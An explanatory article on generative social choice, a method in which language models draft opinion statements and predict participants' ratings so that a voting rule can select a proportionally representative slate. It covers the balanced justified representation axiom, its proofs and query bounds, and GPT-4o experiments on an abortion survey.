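# Generative social choice: using language models to summarise public opinion with guarantees of proportional representation

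## The problem and the two-part method

Generative social choice is a method for making group decisions on open-ended questions, where the outcome is text and nobody has listed the options in advance. Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced it in *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Participants describe their views in their own words. A language model writes short statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint on the question, and predicts how participants would rate them. A voting rule uses those predictions to pick a slate of a few statements, each representing an equal share of the participants.

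### Voting without a list of options

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. In its standard problem, voters rank a small, fixed set of alternatives, such as candidates for an office, or mark the ones they approve. A voting rule then determines the winner from the ballots. Theorists compare rules by which axioms they satisfy, where an axiom is a property that must hold for every possible set of ballots. One of the best known, Condorcet consistency, requires that an alternative win if it would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote.

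All of this assumes a fixed list of alternatives. Voters need the list to fill in their ballots, and the Condorcet axiom has no meaning until "the others" are specified. But some questions come without a list. For instance, OpenAI has asked how far an AI assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, and the answer could be anything a person might write.

Fish and colleagues see two obstacles to voting on such a question. One is that voters can choose only from the options listed. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, as they describe it, British voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. They could not vote for an intermediate arrangement, even if one would have had far more support. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, is more flexible, but residents can still choose only among projects that someone has already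 proposed.

The other obstacle is that organisers do not know what participants think of statements they were never asked about. If someone drafts a promising compromise halfway through the process, the organisers would have to go back to everyone, and do so again for the next draft. Deciding which drafts are worth writing also requires some idea of who would like them. Some voting rules need fewer questions because they rely on preferences having a simple mathematical structure, but that is little help when the alternatives are arbitrary texts.

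A language model can help with both. It can write a statement that no participant submitted, so in principle any sensible text on the topic is a possible outcome. It can also read what a participant wrote about their opinions and reasons, and predict how that person would rate a statement they have never seen. The method uses this prediction in place of a vote. Whether the prediction is good enough for that has to be tested, and the method is structured around this uncertainty.

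### Choosing statements as an election

The method grew out of a more modest problem, the need to summarise the hundreds of statements that a discussion on an existing platform can produce. On Polis, an open-source platform, people submit statements about a policy question and agree or disagree with the statements of others. Taiwan's government commissioned a process built on Polis, called vTaiwan, which led to new rules for ride-sharing and financial technology.

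The obvious method, listing the statements with the most support, can leave nearly half the participants unrepresented. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every statement on the list comes from the first set. To counter this, Polis has a second procedure that sorts participants into clusters and picks statements that distinguish each cluster, but it has no formal guarantee.

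Halpern and colleagues observed that the task is in effect a committee election. The statements are the candidates, an "agree" is an approval vote, and the slate is the committee. Theorists already had fairness axioms for such elections. The basic one is justified representation (JR), which Aziz and colleagues defined in 2017.

With 100 participants and a slate with five places, each place corresponds to 100/5 = 20 people, so any 20 people who all approve the same statement are numerous enough to deserve a place. JR requires that at least one of those 20 approve something on the slate. In general, with *n* participants and *k* places, whenever at least *n*/*k* people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the slate.

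In the 51–49 case, the popularity list fails this test because 20 of the 49 people agree on a statement but approve nothing on the list. Replacing one of the five statements with one that the 49 approve would make the list pass.

JR requires only one satisfied member in a coalition of 20, but it applies to every such coalition at once. Any group that agrees on a statement but approves nothing on the slate can therefore have at most 19 members. JR does not keep the shares in proportion, though, since a slate with one statement for the 51 and four for the 49 would also pass. Fish and colleagues fixed this with a stronger rule, balanced justified representation (BJR), which assigns an equal share of participants to each statement.

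Even with a fixed list, participants are not asked about many of the statements. In the Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 statements, about 5%. Most of the technical work by Halpern and colleagues deals with these missing votes. If the platform decides in advance who sees which statements, then for some slate sizes the number of participants it must question to secure JR grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, which makes the approach hopeless in practice. If it instead uses the votes so far to decide what each new participant sees, the number grows only a little faster than the number of statements, for a slate of fixed size.

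Their candidates, however, were still the statements that people had submitted. Fish and colleagues widened the field to every well-formed statement on the topic, whether or not anyone had written it, which makes the guarantee stronger and the search harder. For example, 20 people may hold much the same view but each put it in a way that some of the others dislike. If no submitted statement is acceptable to all 20, JR over the submitted statements gives them no claim to representation. JR over all possible statements gives them that claim if there is any statement that all 20 would approve.

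### Proof first, measurement second

Social choice theorists want proofs, but nobody can prove much about what a language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore split the work into two parts.

The first part of the method treats the model as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that always answers a certain kind of question correctly. The voting rule uses two kinds of query. A discriminative query returns one participant's utility for one statement, meaning how well the statement captures the participant's view, measured by the rating the participant would give it. A generative query returns the statement that best suits a group of a given size among the listed participants. The voting rule has access only to the answers to its queries, not to the full set of possible statements or anybody's complete preferences. The task is then to prove that, if every answer is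 correct, the resulting slate represents the participants in the required sense.

The second part drops the assumption. The researchers build each query from prompts to a real model and measure how good the answers are.

Results from one part of the method can change the other. In the paper's first version, a guarantee stronger than JR depended on a generative query that included a list of statements to avoid. GPT-4, the model used, often wrote statements very close to ones on the list. The next version redefined the generative query without the list and changed the guarantee to be proved.

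The authors claim that proofs of this kind are "future-proof", because language models keep improving and will answer the queries more reliably. In one sense this is true, because the proof doesn't rely on facts about any particular model, so replacing GPT-4 with a newer model cannot falsify it.

The 2023 theorem holds only if the model answers every query perfectly, which no model does. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, concede that the original guarantees "break down" when the queries perform less than optimally. The 2023 theorem alone gives no formal assurance for a model that errs, whether once in a thousand answers or half the time. The 2025 paper provides a guarantee that weakens gradually as the errors grow. The claim that smaller errors bring a stronger guarantee therefore fits the 2025 theorem much better than the 2023 one, for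 which it was first made.

A better model will not remove every error either, because some errors come from missing information. In an early test on a Polis discussion about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 predict whether participants would approve statements they had already voted on. Its accuracy rose from 57.0% with one comment and two votes from each person to 72.3% with three comments and 20 votes, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers looked through the mistakes, they found that most were cases where a human reader could not have predicted the vote either, so fixing them requires a better questionnaire.

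Answers to a generative query are also hard to check. A perfect query returns the best of all possible statements, and nobody can compute which one that is. Researchers can show that a model's statement beats the ones participants wrote themselves, but not how far it falls short of the ideal. It is reasonable to expect models to improve steadily at this query, but experiments can support that expectation only indirectly.

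### A slate or a single consensus

Most earlier attempts to use language models in group decisions aimed at one statement that everybody could accept. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK to write short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, turned the opinions into 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each candidate, and the candidate with the highest group score won. That score could be the average of the predictions, the prediction for the most dissenting member, or something in between.

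Participants preferred the results to those of a merely prompted model more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. Oddly, the choice of formula did not reliably change the average or lowest level of agreement.

One of their examples shows how a consensus statement can obscure a disagreement. Three people were asked whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Two were broadly content with the limits, though one wanted some of the lower ones reduced. The third said yes, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and that drivers should be educated about fuel and pollution. The statement includes some of the third person's reasons but omits the demand for a lower limit.

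The best-known system of this type is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It too pairs a model that writes candidate statements with a model that predicts each member's preferences, but it converts the predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the first round weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, and that the round after the critiques gave the minority rather more weight than that.

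These are averages over many groups, so they give no assurance to a particular minority in a particular group. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) criticise the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, for the same reason. The method satisfies the Condorcet axiom, so it lets a bare majority override everyone else. For example, if the model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

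Chooi and colleagues keep the single statement but give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group of 30% of the participants can block a statement if they all rank the same 70% of the alternatives above it. Gölz and Procaccia worked on both this method and the original slate method. Both approaches now offer guarantees, but the guarantees protect different things. A veto keeps a minority from ending up with a statement it finds among the worst, while a place on a slate gives it a statement of its own, which need not appeal to anyone outside the group. The slate is also harder to produce, because a generative query has to find the best statement for a group, whereas the veto method only needs random statements drawn from a model.

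Whether a single statement or a slate is better depends on its use. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf, defends the single statement as a shared position on which a group can act. A slate can contain one statement in favour of a ban and another against it, so somebody still has to decide. Volpe (2025), as reported in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the Habermas Machine is named, never made consensus the goal of deliberation. A slate seems better for finding out what a population thinks, because it keeps deep disagreement visible.

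### The papers

The first version of *Generative Social Choice*, from September 2023, dealt only with yes-or-no approval votes and tested GPT-4 on three existing datasets: Polis discussions from Bowling Green and Seattle, and a Reddit thread about global warming. The November 2023 version replaced approvals with graded ratings, introduced BJR and reported a first trial, on chatbot personalisation, with a grant from OpenAI. Fish and colleagues presented the work in July 2024 at EC, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, in New Haven. A March 2025 version reported a second trial, on abortion, which the team had run in August 2024.

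Boehmer and colleagues published the sequel at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They call the first implementation "largely a proof of concept" and add, besides the theorem about imperfect queries, a limit on the slate's total word count and a new implementation, the Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE). The original paper has since appeared as a 52-page article in the *Journal of the ACM* (volume 73, issue 2, 2026), according to the *Working Papers* page of Procaccia's website.

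## The voting rule and its guarantee when queries are answered perfectly

The voting rule builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for a statement that suits an equal share of the participants, sets those people aside as represented, and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if the model answers every query correctly.

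### The two queries

Suppose there are *n* participants and *k* places on the slate. Each participant *i* has a utility *u*ᵢ(*α*) for every possible statement *α*.

The discriminative query, DISC(*i*, *α*), returns *u*ᵢ(*α*). The generative query, GEN(*S*, *r*), takes a set *S* of participants and a number *r*, and returns the statement for which the *r*-th highest rating that members of *S* would give is greatest.

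The number *r* sets how broad the appeal must be. If *r* is 20, the query ranks statements by how much the 20th most enthusiastic member of *S* likes each one, and returns the top statement. The less enthusiastic members may hate it. If *r* equals the size of *S*, the query ranks statements by how much the least enthusiastic member likes each one.

### Why existing axioms did not fit

As the 51–49 case showed, justified representation (JR) does not guarantee proportional shares. The same problem can arise with three people and a slate of three statements. Persons 1 and 2 approve statements P and P′, and person 3 approves Q and Q′. The slate P, Q, Q′ satisfies JR because everyone approves something on it, but persons 1 and 2 make up two-thirds of the group and get only one-third of the places.

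The established remedy is extended justified representation (EJR), which entitles larger coalitions to more. If a coalition is large enough for two places and its members agree on two statements, at least one member must get as much from the slate as those two statements would give. This rules out the slate P, Q, Q′. But EJR measures what each person gets by adding up their ratings of every statement on the slate, which can favour bland statements.

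For example, suppose two people are choosing a slate of two statements. Each has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Both people rate two bland statements 2. The bland pair gives each person a total of 2 + 2 = 4, while the specific pair gives each 3 + 0 = 3, so EJR rejects the specific pair. Fish and colleagues think this is the wrong choice for a slate of opinions, where one statement that captures a person's view is worth more than two that come fairly close. Counting only each person's favourite statement would fix this case, but then P, Q, Q′ would pass again.

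The EJR guarantee also led to near-duplicate statements in the September 2023 version. The process was designed to give people more than one statement they approved, so it often queried the same group repeatedly. On the Reddit thread about global warming, it produced three statements that all called for systemic change combined with new technology. Removing people once they have a statement makes this less likely, because each new query concerns a different group.

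### Balanced justified representation

A slate satisfies BJR if it is possible to assign every participant *i* to a statement *ω*(*i*) on the slate so that two conditions hold:

1. Each statement gets *n*/*k* participants, rounded up or down.
2. There is no coalition of at least *n*/*k* participants, statement *α* and threshold *ϑ* such that every member *i* has *u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *ϑ* but *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *ϑ*.

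The second condition of BJR is that no coalition large enough for a place has an objection. A coalition has an objection if, for some rating level, say 5 out of 6, there is a statement that all its members would rate at that level or higher, while they all rate their own statements below that level.

Both earlier examples now give the result Fish and colleagues want. With three people and three places, each statement on the slate P, Q, Q′ is assigned one person, so person 1 or person 2 has to take Q or Q′. One person is enough for a place here, so that person can object by naming P. In the other example, each person can insist on their specific statement, so only the pair of specific statements satisfies BJR. The political scientist Burt Monroe similarly proposed in 1995 that voters be divided into equal-sized groups with a representative for each.

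BJR implies JR, and it usually also gives large groups a proportional share of the places. Suppose *n* is a multiple of *k*, and a group of at least 3*n*/*k* people, enough for three places, all approve the same statement. Fewer than *n*/*k* of them can be assigned a statement they disapprove of, because *n*/*k* such people would violate BJR. More than 2*n*/*k* of them must therefore be assigned a statement they approve of. Each statement is assigned to only *n*/*k* people, so they must occupy at least three places.

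Rounding can undermine this. In a counterexample from Fish and colleagues, six people fill four places, and persons 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same two statements. The slate contains neither of these. It has one other statement, which only persons 1 and 2 approve, and a separate statement for each of persons 4, 5 and 6. Person 3 has to share person 4's statement, which they dislike, but cannot object alone because a coalition needs at least 6/4 = 1.5 people. BJR therefore allows this slate, even though half the participants get only a quarter of it, while EJR rules it out. Other slates satisfy EJR and fail BJR, so neither axiom implies the other.

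A more common side effect is repetition. If 40% of participants hold exactly the same view, a five-place slate may have to list one statement twice. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, consider redundancy a flaw when the slate must be short, and add a requirement that the chosen opinions differ. On data from Remesh, a platform for online group discussions, their rule achieved the best trade-off between proportional representation and diversity for slates of about one to five opinions. But their definition of BJR is stricter than the original. It lets a coalition object whenever all its members approve some opinion and none of them is assigned to it, even if they all approve the opinions they are assigned to. If everybody approves two opinions and there is only one place, no slate can satisfy this definition.

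The common threshold in the second condition may look odd. It would seem more natural to let a coalition object whenever every member prefers the new statement to their own. But then some populations have no acceptable slate at all. Fish and colleagues prove this with six people, three places and two separate trios. In the first trio, the ratings of three statements X, Y and Z run in a circle:

| | X | Y | Z |
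|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second trio has three statements with the same pattern, and each trio rates the other's statements 0. With three places for two trios, one trio gets at most one of its statements. If the first trio gets only X, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer Y, and two people are enough to deserve a place. If it gets only Y or Z, a different pair has the same objection.

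The common threshold rules out this objection. Person 3 rates Y at 1, so the threshold can be at most 1. If person 2 is assigned to X, they already have a statement they rate at 1.

A drawback of BJR is that it compares ratings between people. It treats a 5 from one participant as equal to a 5 from another, so someone who never rates anything above 3 can join few objections. But the distances between ratings don't matter, because both BJR and GEN use only the order of the ratings.

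### The rule step by step

Fish and colleagues call the rule Process 1. It starts with everyone in *S* and an empty slate, and takes *r* to be *n*/*k*. In each round it does the following:

1. It asks GEN(*S*, *r*) for a statement and adds it to the slate.
2. It uses DISC to find the *r* people in *S* who rate that statement highest, assigns them to it, and removes them from *S*.

After *k* rounds, the slate is full and everyone has a statement. If *n* is not a multiple of *k*, some rounds remove one more person than others.

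As an example, take six people, three places and only four possible statements, so that *r* = 6/3 = 2:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first round, the query compares second-highest ratings, which are 6 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, so the rule picks A and removes persons 1 and 2. Among the four people left, the second-highest rating is 1 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C and 3 for D, so the rule picks C and removes persons 5 and 6. Persons 3 and 4 remain. The lower of their two ratings is 1 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D, so the rule picks B for them.

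Person 3 is assigned B, which they rate 4, but would prefer A, which they rate 5. Everyone else is assigned their favourite of the four statements. An objection needs two people who would both be better off, so the slate A, B, C satisfies BJR.

Statement D is not on the slate, although it is the only one that nobody rates below 3. If the slate had only one place, *r* would be 6 and the query would compare the statements' lowest ratings. D would then win, because its lowest rating is 3 and every other statement's is 0. The same rule therefore favours consensus when there is one place and specific views when there are several.

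Process 1 always satisfies BJR. To see why, take any coalition of at least *n*/*k* people who all rate some statement *α* at *ϑ* or higher. The rule eventually removes everyone, so consider the first round in which it removes a member of this coalition. The whole coalition is still in *S* at the start of that round, so GEN could return *α*, whose *r*-th highest rating is at least *ϑ*. GEN returns the statement with the largest *r*-th highest rating, so the statement it returns must also have an *r*-th highest rating of at least *ϑ*. The rule then removes the *r* people who rate that statement highest, so all of them, including the coalition member, rate it at *ϑ* or higher. At least one member of the coalition therefore has a statement that meets the threshold, as BJR requires.

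The argument covers only the first coalition member to leave, so it doesn't establish how the others fare. A person with unusual views may be left until the last round and get a statement they dislike. But the argument does rule out a group of *n*/*k* such people who could all have had the same better statement.

Process 1 also needs few queries. With 100 participants and five places, it uses five generative queries and at most 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 discriminative ones.

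### When a query cannot cover everyone

The first generative query has to include what every participant wrote. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it matters whether the rule could work with smaller queries.

Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee BJR, or even JR, if each generative query covers at most (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) participants. For 100 people and five places, that is 16. Suppose that all 100 people approve one popular statement, but every group of up to 16 also has a niche statement that only its members approve. A query about any such group can correctly return its niche statement, because all the members approve it, just as they approve the popular one. Five niche statements reach at most 80 people, so at least 20 approve nothing on the slate, though they all approve the popular statement, which no query returned. More queries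 don't help, since each can return another niche statement.

Another theorem covers queries that each involve at most an eighth of the participants. Any process that guarantees JR with such queries needs at least (2/*k*)·e^(*n*/(12*k*)) of them. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 5, this is about 2, fewer than a process would make anyway to fill five places. For *n* = 10,000 and the same *k*, it is about 10⁷², more than any computer could carry out.

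With five places, however, the first result is stronger than the exponential bound. It rules out queries about up to 16% of the participants, no matter how many the process makes, while the exponential bound covers only queries about up to an eighth, or 12.5%. The exponential bound adds something new only when there are seven or more places.

With ten places and 10,000 people, for instance, the bound is about 3 × 10³⁵. The proof divides the population at random among five popular statements, so about 2,000 people approve each. It also gives every group of 500 its own niche statements. A query about 1,250 people includes only about 250 supporters of any popular statement, while 500 of them share a niche statement, so the query returns the niche statement. A popular statement can win only if the query includes twice as many of its supporters as expected, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially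 as the population grows. Ten niche statements satisfy at most 5,000 people. Among the rest, at least 1,000 must support the same popular statement, which is enough to be entitled to a place.

### Sampling from a structured population

These proofs rely on an implausibly large supply of niche statements, one for each arbitrary group of 500 people. Real opinions have more structure. For example, it is hard to write a statement that appeals to people at both ends of a political spectrum but to nobody in the middle.

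Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a standard notion from machine learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of participants such that, for every subset, there is a statement that its members approve and the rest of the set do not. For graded ratings, approving a statement means rating it above some threshold.

If opinions lie on a line and each statement appeals to one stretch of it, the VC dimension is 2, because no stretch can include two people and skip someone between them. With three dimensions of opinion, such as social, fiscal and religious, and statements that each appeal to a box-shaped region, it is 6. In the construction with niche groups of 500, it is at least 500. Even with no assumption about opinions, the number of possible texts limits the VC dimension for yes-or-no approvals to about 20 for each word in a statement, or just under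 1,000 for 50-word statements.

When the VC dimension *d* is limited, the generative queries can use random samples. With five places, each round of the modified process draws a fresh sample of participants, leaves out anyone who already has a statement, and asks for the statement that best suits a group 19% the size of the full sample. It then uses discriminative queries on everyone still unassigned to find those who like that statement most, a group equal to 18% of the whole population.

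The falling percentages allow for sampling error. The sample is large enough that, with high probability, the share of unassigned people who would rate a statement above a given level differs by at most one percentage point between the sample and the population, for all statements and levels at once. An intact coalition of 20% of the population therefore makes up at least 19% of the sample, and a statement that suits 19% of the sample suits at least 18% of the population.

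After five rounds that each assign 18% of the participants to a statement, 10% remain. The process assigns them to any statements that still have room, regardless of how they rated those statements. BJR still holds because a group needs 20% of the participants to have a valid objection.

The required sample size is 16·*C*·*k*⁴·(*d* + ln(*k*/*δ*)), where *δ* is the permitted chance of failure and *C* is a constant. It does not depend on the number of participants, so in principle the same sample would do for a city or a whole country. But doubling *k*, the number of places, multiplies the sample by at least 16. With *k* = 5, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.05, the sample is about 86,000·*C*. Fish and colleagues do not give a value for *C*, but the inequalities in their proof require it to be well above 1, which puts the sample in the millions. Even if *C* were 1 and each person wrote only 100 words, one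 query would contain about 8.6 million words.

If the population is less than twice the required sample, the process includes everyone, so the theorem adds nothing for a survey of 100 people. It is useful because it shows that the exponential barrier comes from artificial preferences. Much smaller samples may work in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that. The discriminative queries still have to cover the whole population.

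### Guarantees for a single statement

BJR guarantees little when the outcome must be one statement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), Carter Blair and Kate Larson obtained fairness guarantees for lotteries over generated statements, but none for choosing a single statement.

Chooi and colleagues did obtain one, for the proportional veto described earlier. The economist Hervé Moulin had shown in 1981 that at least one alternative always survives such vetoes, as *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) recounts. This can fail when there are infinitely many statements, for example if everyone always prefers the next statement in an endless series. Chooi and colleagues add a small slack *ε* and measure a set of statements by the probability that a chosen source, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, produces a statement in it.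 A coalition *T* blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set whose probability exceeds 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*. For a coalition of 30% and a slack of 0.05, the set's probability must exceed 75%. The statements that no coalition blocks form the *ε*-proportional veto core.

Their algorithm draws a batch of random statements, then repeatedly picks a random participant and deletes the remaining statement that person likes least. The last statement left is in the core with high probability. The number of queries of each type grows roughly as 1/*ε*², and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. As with the sampling theorem for slates, the number does not depend on the size of the population, but this result holds however complex opinions are. For a slack of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. This worst-case figure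 looks cautious, because in simulations with 100 artificial voters, a related veto rule that used only 20 voters and 20 statements needed an average slack below 0.002 on all six topics.

The guarantee depends heavily on the source of the statements. If a model rarely produces the kind of statement a minority prefers, that minority will find it harder to gather enough alternatives to block a statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants would have to find the source broadly acceptable, and suggest using a neutral model or statements written from the viewpoints of randomly drawn participants. Finding one statement in the core is easier than computing or approximating the entire core, which *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) lists as an open problem when there are infinitely many alternatives.

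## How language models answer the queries, and what their errors cost

Fish and colleagues implemented the voting rule's two queries with prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on a survey about abortion that 100 US residents completed in August 2024.

### Predicting a rating

Participants answered open questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating in their own words.

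For a discriminative query, the prompt contains all of this, followed by a question asking for a rating of the new statement. The instructions present the task as helping someone fill in a survey by guessing their next answer. GPT-4o outputs a single number, but it also assigns a probability to each of the seven possible ratings, and the query returns the average weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the predicted rating is 4.4. Fractional ratings make ties rarer, which helps when the voting rule picks the 20 people who like a statement most.

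To test the query, Fish and colleagues hid one of a participant's five ratings at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from everything else. The 500 predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Process 1, the voting rule, uses only the order of the ratings, so the researchers also compared pairs of predictions whose true ratings differed. GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and rarely made a mistake when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

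A model could do well on this test without using any information about individuals, by predicting high ratings for popular statements. Fish and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on just the pairs in which two people had rated the same statement. It was still 83.3%, while a model that predicted the same rating for everyone would have scored 50%.

The example statements made the task easier. Two of the five were pro-choice, and participants' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88, so when one rating was hidden, the other was a strong clue to it. Similar clues are available when the voting rule is applied to opinions on abortion, but accuracy may be lower on topics where one of a person's opinions reveals less about their others.

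### Individual opinions or averages

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows why the same-statement figure matters. It splits each survey answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. Across four public datasets, the language models' predictions explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the deviations. In all four, predicting each question's average for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

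In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers.

Newer models did no better. In another dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variation in deviations, while four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

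These results make some high accuracy figures less impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models were given people's interviews and survey answers and then predicted their other survey answers. The predictions matched people's answers 86% as consistently as people matched their own answers when asked again. But according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models that knew only people's demographics reached 74% on the same measure. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with personality questionnaires, similarly concludes that a low average error does not by itself show that a model can predict individuals.

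The abortion test passes the stricter check, probably because participants had written at length about the topic of the statements. The models Ahn and colleagues examined mostly had general information, such as demographics and personality tests. Even so, on ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, also found some individual signal in political opinions. Older models, fine-tuned on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals, tended to predict further choices better than a rule that assumed people always side with their own political camp.

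A generated statement is also something nobody has rated yet. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on a large US survey predicted missing answers well, but did less well on questions that were not in the survey. The discriminative query therefore seems usable when people have written a lot about the exact question, but much less so when organisers have only a general profile of each person.

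### Writing a statement for a group

For the generative query, Fish and colleagues first tried a single prompt that described the participants and asked for the statement that would best suit a group of a given size. The results did not respond enough to the size. The task has two parts, finding people who could agree and writing something that suits them all, and GPT-4o was good only at the second. The final version leaves the first part to a clustering algorithm:

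1. GPT-4o summarises each participant's written answers as a list of short points. The summaries leave out the ratings, so that new statements do not drift towards the five examples.
2. The program picks 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates how well each one fits each participant. This turns every participant into a list of 50 numbers.
3. The clustering algorithm uses the numbers to find like-minded groups. With 100 participants and five places, the first round has five groups of 20, plus two groups of ten and two of five, each formed around a random participant.
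4. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group. The prompt has it list common themes and disagreements first, then write as one imaginary person, with the aim of pleasing the least satisfied member.
5. The discriminative query predicts how all the remaining participants would rate each candidate, including unused statements from earlier rounds. The candidate with the highest 20th-highest rating wins.

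The method uses small groups because their members are likely to agree on more, which allows a more specific statement. Step 5 then checks whether that statement also appeals to enough people outside the group.

To test GPT-4o's writing, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared the model's statements with the four that the members had written. A statement's score was the lowest of the four members' predicted ratings. A single generated statement scored higher than all four human ones in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%. If the model wrote no better than the participants, these figures would be 20% and 50%, because it wrote one of the five statements in the first comparison and four of the eight in the second.

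Participants never saw the generated statements, so this test used the discriminative query to evaluate them. This makes the 79.0% less convincing than it looks, because choosing the best of four statements by predicted rating favours those whose ratings the model overestimates, and the same predictions then determine whether the chosen statement wins. The 61.1% doesn't have this selection problem, but it also depends on the model's predictions of what people would like.

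A further test ran the whole query on 50 random sets of 80 participants. The goal was to find a statement that at least 20 people in each set would rate highly, as the voting rule must do in its second round. Starting from one group of ten, about half the attempts came close to the maximum rating, but some fell far short. With four groups to choose from, almost all succeeded, again according to the predicted ratings.

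### Word budgets and imperfect answers

Boehmer and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the answers to the queries contain errors. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word budget. If *n* participants share a budget of *B* words, a statement of *c* words needs *c*·*n*/*B* supporters. With 100 participants and a 100-word budget, for example, 20 people can claim a 20-word statement.

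The adapted rule, cost-BJR (cBJR), assigns participants to each statement in proportion to its length. As in BJR, no coalition large enough to warrant another statement may have an objection. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a slate with one statement of equal length for each side would be misleading. cBJR instead requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the majority view.

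The generative query also changes to take a rating level and a word limit. It returns the statement within that limit that the most people would rate at that level or higher. The voting rule starts at the highest level and tries different lengths. When it finds a statement with enough supporters for its length, it adds the statement to the slate and removes as many of those supporters as the length requires. If it finds no such statement at any length, it moves down a level.

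Four numbers describe the errors:

- *β* is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- *γ* is the share of the possible supporters that a generated statement is sure to reach. If *γ* is 0.8 and the best statement would have 50 supporters, the query may return one with only 40.
- *δ* is the number of rating levels by which those supporters' enthusiasm may fall short of the level requested.
- *μ* allows for GPT-4o's habit of writing less than the word limit permits. If *μ* is 0.9 and the limit is 50 words, the query only has to compete with the best statement of up to 45 words.

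Boehmer and colleagues prove that, with errors of this size, the slate satisfies (2*β* + *δ*, 1/(*γμ*))-cBJR. The first number is the slack in ratings, and the second is how many times larger than normal a coalition must be for the guarantee to apply.

The error *β* counts twice because it can do harm at two points. Suppose a coalition would rate some statement 6, *β* is 1, and the generative query is perfect. The predicted ratings may be only 5, so the rule may not detect the coalition's support until it has moved down to level 5. At that level, it may already have assigned a member of the coalition to another statement that the member is predicted to rate 5 but would actually rate 4, which is two levels below what the coalition could have had.

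With *β* = *δ* = 1, *γ* = 0.8 and *μ* = 0.9, the slack is 2 + 1 = 3 rating levels, and the size factor is 1/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.39. A coalition that would normally need 20 people therefore needs at least 28 for the guarantee to apply. On the scale from 0 to 6, if 28 people would all rate some statement 6, at least one of them must get a statement they rate 3 or higher. If they would all rate it only 3, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0, which any statement meets.

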